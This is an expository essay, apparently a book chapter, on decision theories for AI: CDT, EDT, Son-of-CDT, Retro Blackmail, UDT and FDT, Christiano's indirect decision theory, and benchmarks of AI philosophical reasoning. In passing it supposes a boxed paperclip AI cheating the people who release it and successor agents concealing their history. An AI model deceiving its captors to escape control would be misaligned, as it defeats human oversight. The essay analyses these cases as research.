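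EDT can also go wrong without a remarkable predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR Blackmail counts against EDT but offer a case they consider stronger. Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to torture their prisoner, John. In each of two rounds, they show him a light whose colour matches the result 90% of the time, red for torture and green for release. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he decides the same way each time. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light he sees may be rigged, which makes it weaker evidence, so the chance is somewhere between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying only makes the light less informative.

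Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this calculation depends on a disputed view about how people should update their beliefs when they don't know which round they are in. The memory loss would be strange for a human, but operators routinely restart programs with no record of earlier runs. The case also works with twins who make the same choices, which is easy to arrange with software.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

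A CDT agent can ignore the researcher's message about the scandal, but it is vulnerable to a real threat. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the trading program at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the program can stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse, again has the program's code, and will release the virus only when quite sure that the program will pay.

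Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million or more, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the code showed that the program would refuse, the researcher would expect to lose $150 million and get nothing, and so would not release the virus, and the program would lose nothing. EDT agents do no better, because they also take the release of the virus as given and then choose the smaller loss.

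This result depends on how often the researcher attacks programs that refuse. Suppose the researcher always attacks programs that pay, and mistakenly attacks a fraction f of those that refuse. Programs that pay lose $100 million each, while those that refuse lose an average of f × $150 million, so refusing is the better policy if f is less than two thirds. If the researcher attacks every program regardless of the prediction, f is 1 and refusing increases the loss from $100 million to $150 million.

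Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, finds it absurd to refuse a blackmailer in his critique *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines someone who can keep a ruinous secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and who is certain never to face a similar situation again. He thinks this person should obviously pay. A habit of refusing might well have prevented the blackmail, but in his view that no longer matters once the blackmail has happened. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement to the other from neutral premises.

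### Do these problems reward irrationality?

Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and the same reply extends to these cases. Lewis argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that there was no million there when the two-boxers chose, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The same reasoning defends a program that defects against its copy, since the copy was going to defect anyway and cooperating would have left the program with 0.

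Lewis didn't think this answer should convince his opponents. He argued that a predictor couldn't credibly offer a million dollars for whichever choice is irrational according to EDT, because attaching the money to a choice would make that choice good news, and EDT would then recommend it. Evidential theorists therefore don't have to accept that someone could knowingly make a rational choice and still expect to be poorer for it, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to what an agent will do, not how it decides, so any agent can get the money by predictably taking one box. Whether an agent's winnings are the right measure of its rationality is also disputed.

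Lewis's defence is less reassuring for an AI designer than it might be for someone already facing the boxes. The designer chooses the code before anyone copies or reads it, so that choice causes what the copies do and what the predictors expect. A convinced causal theorist could think defecting is rational and still build a program that cooperates, much as some would train themselves to one-box before the prediction is made.

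Schwarz accepts that the designer's question is sensible, but he would answer it by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. If each program in the Prisoner's Dilemma cares about the other's score as much as its own, it will try to maximise the total. When the copy cooperates, the total is 4 if the program cooperates and 3 if it defects. When the copy defects, the totals are 3 and 2. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases, without any special theory of copies. Similarly, a CDT agent will refuse the extortionist if it dislikes giving in enough to accept the extra loss of $50 million.

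This alternative works for ordinary people, who often cooperate out of concern for others and resist threats out of pride. It is less attractive for an AI whose goals the designers are trying to get exactly right, because a strong taste for defiance might affect its behaviour in many situations unrelated to extortion.

### How often would an AI meet such cases?

Everitt and colleagues argue that Newcomblike problems are fairly common, because even a weak predictor can create one if the stakes are high enough. Their everyday examples include employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy and parents guessing what their children intend. A predictor that can read an AI's source code should be considerably more accurate. But they note that a chess-playing algorithm is safely separate from its environment, which has no information about the algorithm except its moves. How often an AI meets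 these problems therefore depends on where people use it and who has access to its code.

Schwarz, by contrast, thinks that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise, but he grants that ones like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma arguably come up a lot. Many of those are repeated, though, which gives even a CDT agent a causal reason to cooperate or to refuse a threat, since its behaviour today affects how others treat it later. The two theories most clearly recommend different actions in one-off encounters, or in the last of a series.

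Even if copies of an AI are common, they may not often be opponents. Two copies that want the same outcome in the world have no conflict of interest, so the Prisoner's Dilemma can't arise between them. It can arise if each copy cares about its own score or serves a different owner. The threshold of 0.75 also roughly indicates how similar two different systems would have to be in a game with these payoffs, and it isn't obvious that a shared design or similar training would be enough.

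A thief with a copy of a trading program could test whether it gives in to extortion by showing the copy a fake demand, and could repeat the test as often as necessary. If the program's choices involve some randomness, the thief would learn only how often it pays, but that is enough to plan extortion against a program that nearly always gives in.

Predicting by experiment has a drawback for the thief, however, because the program may not be able to tell a test from a real demand. Suppose a CDT agent in Counterfactual Blackmail thinks there is a chance t that it is the copy under test, and cares only about the real program's money. Refusing makes the thief call off the attack if the agent is the copy, but costs $150 million if it is the real program. The expected loss from refusing is therefore (1 − t) × $150 million, while paying loses at least $100 million, so a CDT agent should refuse if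 t is more than one third. A thief who can predict the answer by reading the code, without running it, gives the agent no such reason to refuse.

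## Would a self-improving AI correct its own decision theory?

The main objection to working out decision theory in advance is that a self-improving AI could correct its own. A seed AI will start with many flawed parts, and its designers expect it to find and replace them. Its decision theory may be one of those parts. If that theory makes the AI lose money to anyone who can read its code, the AI has a good reason to change the code, so it isn't obvious why people should have to fix the theory beforehand.

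The AI might correct its decision theory in either of two ways. It could notice that its present rule leads to losses and install a better one, judging "better" by the rule it already has. Or its designers could leave the question open and have the AI study it, much as a human philosopher would. Soares and Fallenstein raise the objection themselves. They grant that agents that follow CDT or EDT and can rewrite themselves would avoid many of the losses that copies and predictors can inflict on them, but they argue that such agents wouldn't end up with a satisfactory theory.

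### Two chances to change

Their argument uses a timeline in which a CDT agent knows it will play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs as before.

1. At time 1, the agent may rewrite its code.
2. At time 2, someone copies it.
3. At time 3, each copy may rewrite its own code.
4. At time 4, the copies play the game.

At time 1, any change the agent makes to its code will pass to both players, and CDT counts this as an effect of the rewrite. If the agent leaves its code alone, both players will defect and get 1. If it rewrites its code to cooperate, both will cooperate and get 2, so it chooses the rewrite.

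The new code also has to govern what the agent does at time 3. If the agent only planned to cooperate and kept using CDT to decide on later rewrites, each copy would use its second chance to switch back to defection, hoping to get 3 from a partner that still cooperates, and both would end up with 1. To get 2, the agent has to stop using CDT both in the game and in decisions about its own code.

Now suppose the agent had no opportunity to rewrite its code at time 1. At time 3 there are two programs, and neither can affect the other. Each therefore evaluates the rewrite as CDT evaluates the game itself. Leaving the code alone is worth 1 more than installing cooperation, whatever the other program does, so both leave it alone.

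The agent has the same preferences at both times, but its choice can no longer cause the same things. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences combined with its method of constructing counterfactuals, and they argue that a CDT agent's target changes over time. At time 1 the agent can foresee this change and will give something up to prevent it. An agent following CDT therefore wants to replace it, which means that CDT lacks reflective stability.

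So far this favours the objection, since the agent does want to change. What matters is which rule it would change to.

### Deriving Son-of-CDT

Suppose the rewrite takes place at 7 a.m. The agent considers every policy π that it could install and chooses the one with the highest

E[U | do(install π at 7 a.m.)].

Installing a policy affects what other people conclude from reading the new code, but not what they had already learned from the old code.

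In Newcomb's problem, for example, if the predictor will examine the new code at 8 a.m., installing a one-boxing policy makes box B likely to be full, so the agent installs one. But if the predictor examined the old code at 6 a.m. and used it to predict what the agent would install, nothing the agent installs can affect box B, and a two-boxing policy gets $1,000 more. The best code by CDT's standard therefore takes one box when the prediction uses information from after 7 a.m., and both boxes when it uses information from before.

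This rule is called Son-of-CDT. *Son of CDT*, an article on the online explanatory site Arbital, says that the moment when the CDT agent writes the new code has "magical significance" for the new agent. The rule depends on when the predictor's information left the agent. Someone who copied the code at 6 a.m., before the rewrite, and first reads it at noon is still studying the old program.

According to Arbital, all the agent's later descendants keep the same dividing line, 7 a.m. At 9 a.m., a Son-of-CDT agent would not install a successor that moves the line to 9, because that successor would two-box against everyone who had examined the code between 7 and 9. It also would not move the line back to 6, because by its own standard it would then give up $1,000 in some cases for nothing.

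A CDT agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible wouldn't simply install a logical decision theory, even though a successor that used one would get rich in Newcomb's problem and could use the money to make paperclips. (Under logical decision theories, which include timeless and updateless decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm that others may also run or predict.) This successor would act differently from the one the CDT agent would choose only when the prediction came from the old code. In those cases, the CDT agent expects the logical successor to turn down $1,000 without causing any benefit. It would prefer the logical successor only if switching on a new agent made the predictor look again, which would be a special feature of the problem.

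The derivation also assumes that other agents respond only to what the successor does or would do. If the CDT agent expected someone to pay a fortune to programs that choose the first option in alphabetical order, purely for using that rule, it would build a successor that uses it.

### Retro Blackmail

The exception for old information matters if that information stays useful. Soares and Fallenstein devised the Retro Blackmail problem to show how old information could remain dangerous.

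As in Counterfactual Blackmail, the trading program must pay $100 million or lose $150 million to a virus, which the researcher will release only if confident that the program will pay. This time, the researcher has the program's original source code. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the program can install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. Both sides know all of this, so the researcher has to predict from the original code whether the program will install the patch.

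Let p be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. CDT treats p as independent of the program's decision, because the researcher is working from code that the program can no longer change.

| | Virus released (probability p) | Not released | Expected loss as CDT calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | Refuses; loses $150 million | Loses nothing | p × $150 million |
| Don't install it | Pays $100 million | Loses nothing | p × $100 million |

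The patch looks worse by p × $50 million, so the program doesn't install it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the original code had led the program to install the patch, the researcher would have foreseen that too, and the program would have lost nothing.

A CDT agent might pay to stay vulnerable. If it is certain that the copy in the researcher's model declines the patch, p is 1. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would give up $49 million to prevent anyone from patching it, since losing $149 million in total is still better than losing $150 million.

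Acting earlier doesn't help. Suppose the program considers the patch on the day it is first switched on, years before the theft. It reasons that future blackmailers will consult the original code, that its own decision can't affect what a copy of that code does, and that being ready to pay is therefore the better option. A CDT agent will reach the same conclusion whenever it considers the patch. The people who write the original code can prevent the problem, because their choice does cause what every copy will do. This is the most direct reason to think that a seed AI's starting decision theory matters.

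The example depends on a researcher who is remarkably good at prediction. A seed AI might rewrite itself thousands of times, and predicting the final version's behaviour from the first would usually be much harder than predicting one decision about one patch. But developers keep old versions, and some publish them, so the original code may well survive. A CDT agent has ordinary causal reasons to guard or delete those copies.

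It may also have a causal reason to accept the patch if the researcher makes the prediction by running the code. The program might then be the test copy, in which case it could prevent the attack, as in Counterfactual Blackmail.

### A demand for $9.99

Yudkowsky drew a more sweeping conclusion in his 2018 exchange with Cohen, who was more than 99% confident that an aligned superintelligence following CDT would secure a good future. Yudkowsky's example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts or refuses it. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

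Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal to an agent that follows a logical decision theory and predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent takes this policy as given and offers $9.99, because that leaves it with one cent and any lower offer would leave it with nothing. The other agent adopted the policy because it had simulated the CDT agent and found that the CDT agent would give in. Nobody would have a reason to demand such a split from an agent that would rather get nothing than accept it.

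Cohen asked why the first AGI couldn't turn itself into that kind of agent before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky answered that the CDT agent would see no point in doing so. It predicts that the future rival will make the same demand of whatever successor the CDT agent builds. A defiant successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent, so the CDT agent builds the compliant one. The rival can foresee this by simulating the original agent, which is why the demand works.

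The rival can exploit a CDT agent this way only if it bases its demand on the agent's original code, as the researcher does in Retro Blackmail. If the rival reads only the successor's current code, the agent's rewrite causally affects the rival's policy, so CDT recommends building a successor that refuses the demand.

Cohen thought ancestry was too vague to support this. A CDT agent can create many kinds of aligned agents, and it isn't clear which of them count as its "sons". If the rival would treat any kind fairly, the CDT agent will create that kind. If the rival treats none fairly, it must be mistreating every agent created after a CDT agent has existed, and at least one human has already been a causal decision theorist. He asked whether an AGI built on a logical decision theory would be offered one cent because its human designer had a CDT ancestor.

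Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would reliably converge on, and that it is as well defined as CDT. That is a fair answer for Newcomb's problem, where the derivation gives one clear rule, but it is less convincing for bargaining. There, what a CDT agent installs depends on the adversaries it expects, and the adversaries' policies depend on what they expect it to install. Nobody in the exchange worked out which policies the two sides would settle on.

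Linda Linsefors, another participant, pointed out that the rival needs to know the successor's history. The successor could conceal it, pretend that it had always followed a logical decision theory, or leave the rival unsure. Concealment has physical effects, so a CDT agent can see its value.

Suppose the rival can't distinguish CDT's descendants from agents that never offer more than an even split. If the rival accepts any offer of at least $5, it gets $5 from every agent. If it insists on $9.99, it gets that sum from CDT's descendants and nothing from the others. Insisting on $9.99 earns more only if CDT's descendants make up more than about half of the agents it can't tell apart. Concealment therefore protects CDT's descendants only if enough other agents resemble them. The first AGI might lack this protection, because its origin might be very well documented and there might be few other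 agents like it.

Cohen had a separate answer, though he admitted that relying on it would concede a good deal. He argued that the first AGI, if nothing limits it, will gain a decisive advantage and ensure that nobody ever builds a challenger. Even a limited AGI meets the usual standard for averting catastrophe only if it can prevent dangerous rivals, and once it has done so, it gains nothing further from a better decision theory. This seems right for rivals on Earth, but it doesn't cover powerful agents elsewhere in the universe, which the AI can't prevent from existing. The likely loss there is that the AI gets a poor share of what it could gain by bargaining with them. That may be a large loss in absolute terms without being the kind of disaster most people worry about from AGI.

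Another, more general reply to worries about Son-of-CDT is that designers who trust a CDT agent's decisions should trust its decision to install a successor, while those who don't already have a problem before it rewrites anything. The reply is correct in one respect, because in Retro Blackmail the rewriting only fails to remove a weakness the agent already had. The case against self-correction is therefore no stronger than the case that CDT was mistaken to begin with. A committed causal theorist can regard Son-of-CDT as a rational agent in an unlucky position, even when it pays the blackmailer.

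### Beliefs or values?

Researchers disagree about whether decision theories are more like factual beliefs or ultimate goals. Intelligent agents that start with different beliefs about the boiling point of water will come to agree because they can test those beliefs, but they need not come to share ultimate goals, however intelligent they become.

Those who compare decision theories to values point out that different starting theories lead to different end points. In Retro Blackmail, suppose an EDT agent is offered the patch before it knows whether the researcher will attack. It treats its own acceptance as evidence that the researcher's model also accepts, which would mean no attack. Accepting has an expected loss of zero and declining has an expected loss of $100 million, so the EDT agent accepts. The CDT agent would pay to avoid the same patch, so the two agents end up different even though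 each has corrected itself by its own standard.

EDT is still not a safe starting point. An EDT agent that first considers the matter after the virus is out will pay, like a CDT agent, and Soares and Fallenstein think EDT has similar trouble remaining stable. The result of an AI correcting its own decision theory therefore depends on the theory it starts with and on what it has already learned when it makes the correction.

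The opposing view is that capable agents' decision theories would differ little compared with how much they would agree. For example, almost any capable agent that expects to be copied will arrange to cooperate with its copies. Supporters compare decision theories with prior probabilities, the degrees of belief an agent holds before seeing any evidence. Agents with different priors converge within broad classes, but they don't all converge, because no evidence can persuade an agent of something to which it gave zero probability. Perhaps all the minds that anyone will actually build fall into the same class. Proponents call this idea unstudied and don't claim to be confident in it.

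The agreement over copies is also only partial. A CDT agent arranges to cooperate with copies that will inherit its commitment, but not with an identical program that already exists in a place it can't affect. An agent following a logical decision theory would cooperate with both.

Observation can't settle the disagreement between CDT and EDT the way it can settle the boiling point of water. A CDT agent can watch a thousand people play Newcomb's problem and agree with an EDT agent about every fact, including that the one-boxers got rich. It still concludes that each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The two agents disagree about something that didn't happen, so no observation will show either to be wrong. In this respect, decision theories look more like values. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent's values also change as it reflects on them, and how they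 change depends partly on how it reasons about evidence and decisions.

More capable language models have tended to favour EDT's answers over CDT's, which might be a sign of convergence. But training a model on games against its own copies can move it towards CDT, so what a model favours may depend more on its training than on its intelligence.

If decision theories are like values, designers could treat them the way some propose to treat values. They could try to build an AI that avoids actions that make sense only under a decision theory people might reject on reflection. The AI would also help people work out which theory they accept, and would do much of that inquiry itself. Designers would then no longer rely on the AI to repair itself by its own standard.

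### Christiano's indirect decision theory

In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an exact version of this plan. Christiano begins with a familiar way to avoid writing down one's values. Let U(w) be how good a person would judge the possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. A powerful AI should then choose the action a with the highest

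E[U(w) | do(a)].

This leaves the person's values for later but still uses "do(a)", so it commits the AI to some account of counterfactuals now. Christiano's proposal is to move the reflection one step closer to the choice. Let U′(a) be how good the person would judge the *action* a to be after the same process. The AI chooses the action with the highest

E[U′(a)].

The second expression contains no counterfactual. The AI is uncertain about a judgement, which it can estimate as it estimates anything else. During reflection, the person would settle whether the right counterfactuals are causal, evidential or logical, along with other questions.

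In the meantime the AI acts on its best guess, and this can work better than one might expect. Suppose it faces Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and thinks there is a 60% chance that its designers would, on reflection, score the choices as EDT does. On that scoring one box is better by $979,000, and on CDT's scoring two boxes are better by $1,000. Weighted by their probabilities, the judgements favour one box by $587,400 against $400. The AI would take one box even if it gave the evidential scoring only a 1% chance. (These numbers assume that a dollar on one scoring is worth the same as a dollar on the other, and a causal theorist might not agree to that.)

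Christiano admits that the move feels like cheating. He agrees that a successful AI will still have to reason well about the consequences of its actions, and that its builders will have to solve this algorithmic problem under any definition. But the definition avoids committing prematurely to one philosophical account of consequences. He also thinks U′ may be easier to define than U, because possible worlds are enormous and someone might have to become a very different person to judge them, whereas actions are closer to ordinary experience.

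One possible problem is that the reflecting person has to foresee what each action would lead to. Christiano considers this a modest requirement, because the process only needs to be as wise as the AI. If the AI can't anticipate some wonderful consequence of an action, it couldn't have taken that consequence into account anyway.

Christiano is less sure about how the system would work internally. A superintelligent system probably won't list its possible actions, score each one and take the best. It will have to decide what to think about and for how long, and it may consist of many components that each pursue part of the task. Maximising the expected value of U might be the principle that organises such a system, and it isn't clear that maximising the expected value of U′ could play the same role. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker and subtler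 one than people often assume.

Soares and Fallenstein reply to plans of this kind that the builders must still trust the system with at least one decision. If anything, this understates the difficulty. An AI estimating U′ has to make many decisions before it has the answer, such as which lines of thought to follow, which offers to accept while it is still thinking, and whether to reply to a threat. It makes them with whatever procedure it already has. That procedure needn't be correct, but it has to be good enough not to ruin the inquiry or commit the AI to something it can't undo.

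### Good and bad philosophy

Dai goes further than Christiano in wanting the AI to do the work. In 2019 he wrote that any decision theory people come up with may have flaws that other agents can exploit. He thought it would be better to spend a superhuman amount of computation on finding and fixing such flaws than on acting on any particular theory, at least until the inquiry leads to a different recommendation. Ideally, then, a seed AI would solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy. That can include questioning the standard by which it has been judging theories, which a CDT agent does not do when it chooses a successor.

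The plan moves the difficulty into metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Dai has described two ways to build an AI that is good at philosophy. Designers could have it consult the minds of human philosophers without understanding how those philosophers reason, or they could understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm.

He thinks an AI might recover more easily from a mistake in metaphilosophy than from one in decision theory. Humans evidently don't follow a decision theory that would lead them, by its own standards, to the correct one. But they do seem to reason about philosophy in a way that gradually corrects itself, and an AI that began with roughly the human approach might keep improving. This is more a hopeful guess than an argument, since Newcomb's problem has divided philosophers for so long.

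Dai also regards bad philosophy by the AI as a serious risk. He worries less about the AI adopting CDT than about other mistakes, such as spending too long simulating another agent before making a deal. The other agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to commit in advance to accepting only terms that favour it. By the time the AI understands its opponent, its bargaining position is worse. The AI could make this mistake while researching how to avoid it.

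Yudkowsky had rejected plans of this sort in 2012. He thought it possible for an AI to answer a philosophical question that its makers couldn't, but very unreliable for people to claim that a certain computation would give the right answer when they had no idea how to find it themselves. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because they are precise questions that need more calculation than a human brain can manage. Anyone who knew the procedure could probably run it with little computing power. To illustrate, he imagined someone announcing a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

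Dai's best answer is an analogy with factoring a very large number, where it is much easier to look for a factoring algorithm than to search for the factors by hand. Similarly, working out how to do philosophy might be the faster way to solve decision theory. But the analogy is too favourable, because anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them, so they hardly need to understand or trust the algorithm. With decision theory, they would also need some way to recognise a correct answer.

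### What a proof checker can and can't settle

AI systems have achieved a great deal where such a check exists. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which filled roughly 15,000 pages. For the new one, the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The project took 24 days.

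On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. No one could read that much code in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several proof checkers had confirmed that the argument was valid.

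Even a valid proof would have been worthless if the formal statement did not correctly express the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on experts in number theory and Lean who had carefully examined that statement. This was the only part of the certification that depended directly on human judgement, and it was manageable because mathematicians had agreed for more than 150 years on what Riemann had conjectured.

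Decision theory has many statements that a computer could check in the same way. "A CDT agent in Retro Blackmail loses $100 million" follows from the definitions, and both one-boxers and two-boxers accept it. A computer could also check whether a given rule earns at least as much as any other in a given class of games. But nobody has yet found a generally accepted way to formalize "this agent always takes the best available action", because people disagree about what "best" means. The AI systems in mathematics looked for proofs of statements that were already agreed on, and decision theory doesn't yet have an agreed statement for them to prove.

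DTBench, a recent benchmark for language models from Redwood Research, has 537 multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, 407 of them have objectively correct answers, such as what a given decision theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitude, such as whether it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count towards the score because they have no objectively correct answers.

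There is little room for improvement on decision theory questions that have correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, where guessing would get 40%. Such an AI already knows what the rival theories imply, so if it chooses badly between them, it probably won't be because it misunderstands them.

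Cooper and colleagues measured performance on questions without agreed answers by having models rate 1,461 arguments about positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, then comparing the ratings with those of human experts. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, and others independently rated some of them. The experts agreed with one another much more than with the models. This comparison is part of an index that also tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. In August 2026 the best model scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

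These measures are useful and make Yudkowsky's 2012 refusal look too strict about the skills involved. People can evidently judge whether an argument in decision theory is good, and models are learning to do it. But a model with a perfect score would only have matched the judgement of a few experts. Checking for consistency can expose a bad reasoner but can't settle the choice between CDT and EDT, because a reasoner can follow either one consistently.

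Some people hope to get beyond the level of today's experts without an answer key. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a process in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on the fact that people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this ability may run out at some level, and that equally skilled reasoners might reach different conclusions. The second possibility is a real concern in decision theory, where anyone grading papers on Newcomb's problem for skill alone would have to give top marks to both David Lewis and several of his opponents.

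The same essay presents a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that makes more use of checkable questions. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, such as giving more weight to intuitions about particular cases or to simplicity. They would then trust whichever approach did best in mathematics, science and forecasting to answer questions that nobody can check. This might well identify the more careful reasoners, but it may not favour either causal or evidential decision theory, because convinced supporters of each can make identical forecasts and prove identical theorems. The right answer might depend on starting intuitions that the checkable questions don't test.

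Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks such systems would probably at least come closer than humans do. In an interview for Forethought, which published the essay, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the ladder requires. Dai's interview with Forethought covers a related worry, that the leading systems' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

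Such a lag would matter because an AI that is brilliant at everything checkable could soon be powerful enough to make binding commitments, copy itself widely and rewrite its own code before anyone had good reason to trust its opinion of Newcomb's problem. It could still help its designers greatly in the meantime. For each candidate theory, it could prove which predictors can exploit an agent that follows the theory and which rule such an agent would adopt in its place, and a computer could check every line of the proof. The designers would then know exactly what losses each theory would lead to, but they would still have to decide which of those losses were mistakes.

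## What do updateless and functional decision theories change?

Dai, Yudkowsky and their colleagues think that paying the extortionist and defecting against one's own copy are plain mistakes. They built updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) to avoid them. These theories differ from CDT and EDT in two ways. The agent chooses a policy instead of an action, and it treats that choice as the output of an algorithm that others may also run or study. An agent could adopt either change without the other, and each has drawbacks.

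### Choosing a policy

A CDT agent pays in Counterfactual Blackmail because the virus has already been released by the time the agent decides. But if the same agent could order a new program before anyone read the code, it would order one that refuses to pay. Soares and Fallenstein remove this inconsistency by having the agent always decide as if it were ordering the program. Such an updateless agent considers every possible policy, finds the one with the highest expected utility according to its starting beliefs, and takes the action that this policy assigns to what it has observed.

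The best-known test is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in 2009. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sets the stakes at $10 and $100. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives it $100. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

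An agent that updates on the result of the coin toss refuses to pay, since it would get nothing for its $10. An updateless agent compares the expected values of the policies before the toss. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 and refusing is worth $0, so it pays.

It wouldn't pay in every version. If the chance of heads is h, a policy of paying is worth −$10 × h + $100 × (1 − h), which is positive only when h is below 10/11, or about 91%, so an agent that expected to be asked 95% of the time would refuse. Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect, though. With a fair coin and predictions that are correct with probability q, paying is worth 50q − 5 dollars and refusing is worth 50(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.55.

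Despite its name, an updateless agent still uses evidence. In Dai's example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones, and it states the probability of red before each draw. Under the scoring rule he used, the best policy is to state the proportion of red among the balls that remain, so after one red ball the AI says 4/9, the same answer that ordinary updating gives. An updateless agent behaves differently from one that updates only when something it cares about depends on what it would have done after a different observation.

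### Choosing for every copy

Policy selection alone doesn't solve Retro Blackmail, where the researcher predicts the program's behaviour from its original code. An agent that ranks policies by their causal effects still treats the behaviour of that old code as fixed, so it pays the researcher.

UDT and FDT also change what the agent imagines altering when it considers an option. A CDT agent imagines altering a physical event, the output of one machine, while a UDT or FDT agent imagines a different answer to the mathematical question of what its algorithm returns for a given input. Every machine that runs the algorithm on that input must then give the new answer, and every accurate prediction must match it. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarizes this as choosing as though controlling the algorithm's logical output. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar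 idea independently.

Such an agent cooperates with its own copy because it considers only two cases: both programs cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

The table shows the effect of each change alone. It assumes that Omega reads the agent's code after the agent has settled on a policy, and that the program in Retro Blackmail has no chance to install a patch.

| Problem | Policy selection with causal counterfactuals | Algorithmic view, but updating on observations | Both changes |
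|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pays the $10 | Refuses | Pays the $10 |
| Retro Blackmail, virus released | Pays | Pays | Refuses, so the researcher has no reason to attack |

The algorithmic view can also benefit agents that don't share it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, paired at random for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which kind of agent they face. Suppose 90% follow UDT and the payoffs are as before. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which beats the 1 they would get if they all defected. But the CDT agents average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT agents do worse than the CDT agents even though cooperating is their best option, given that their choices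 are linked. Dai lists this as an open puzzle.

### Would these agents be kind to people?

An agent with a logical decision theory cooperates with its copy because it gets more of what it wants that way. It would normally defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, since the rock will cooperate regardless. Some readers conclude from the cooperation between copies that such agents are friendly by nature, and that even a misaligned superintelligence might leave humanity a few stars as its side of an unspoken bargain, which Soares considers a misunderstanding.

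Suppose people have locked up an AI whose only goal is paperclips, and they offer to release it in return for half the universe. They can't fully understand its code, so they guess there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. They decide that an expected quarter of the universe is better than what they would get from the next AI. They would then release this AI whether or not it was going to keep the bargain, so it gets the whole universe by cheating and only half by keeping the bargain.

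A bargain could work if people understood the AI well enough to tell honest versions from treacherous ones. Soares expects that anyone with that much insight could build an aligned AI instead, and that a real superintelligence would sooner trick its captors than trade with them. These further predictions are open to dispute, but the point about the bargain itself seems right. It means that a sound decision theory would not protect people from an AI with the wrong goals and would make that AI more effective.

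### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, includes both changes but has the agent consider one observation at a time. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, p stands for the agent's starting beliefs and π* for its policy, whatever that turns out to be. On observing o, the agent takes the action a with the highest

E_p[U | π*(o) = a].

The observation determines which entry in the policy the agent is filling in, but p stays the same. UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, has the agent choose the whole policy at once. It adopts the policy π with the highest

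E_p[U | π* = π]

and then looks up its observation in that policy.

Demski and colleagues give an example that separates the two versions. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter erases the agent's memory of this, tells it that it is now choosing for the second time, and has it press again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

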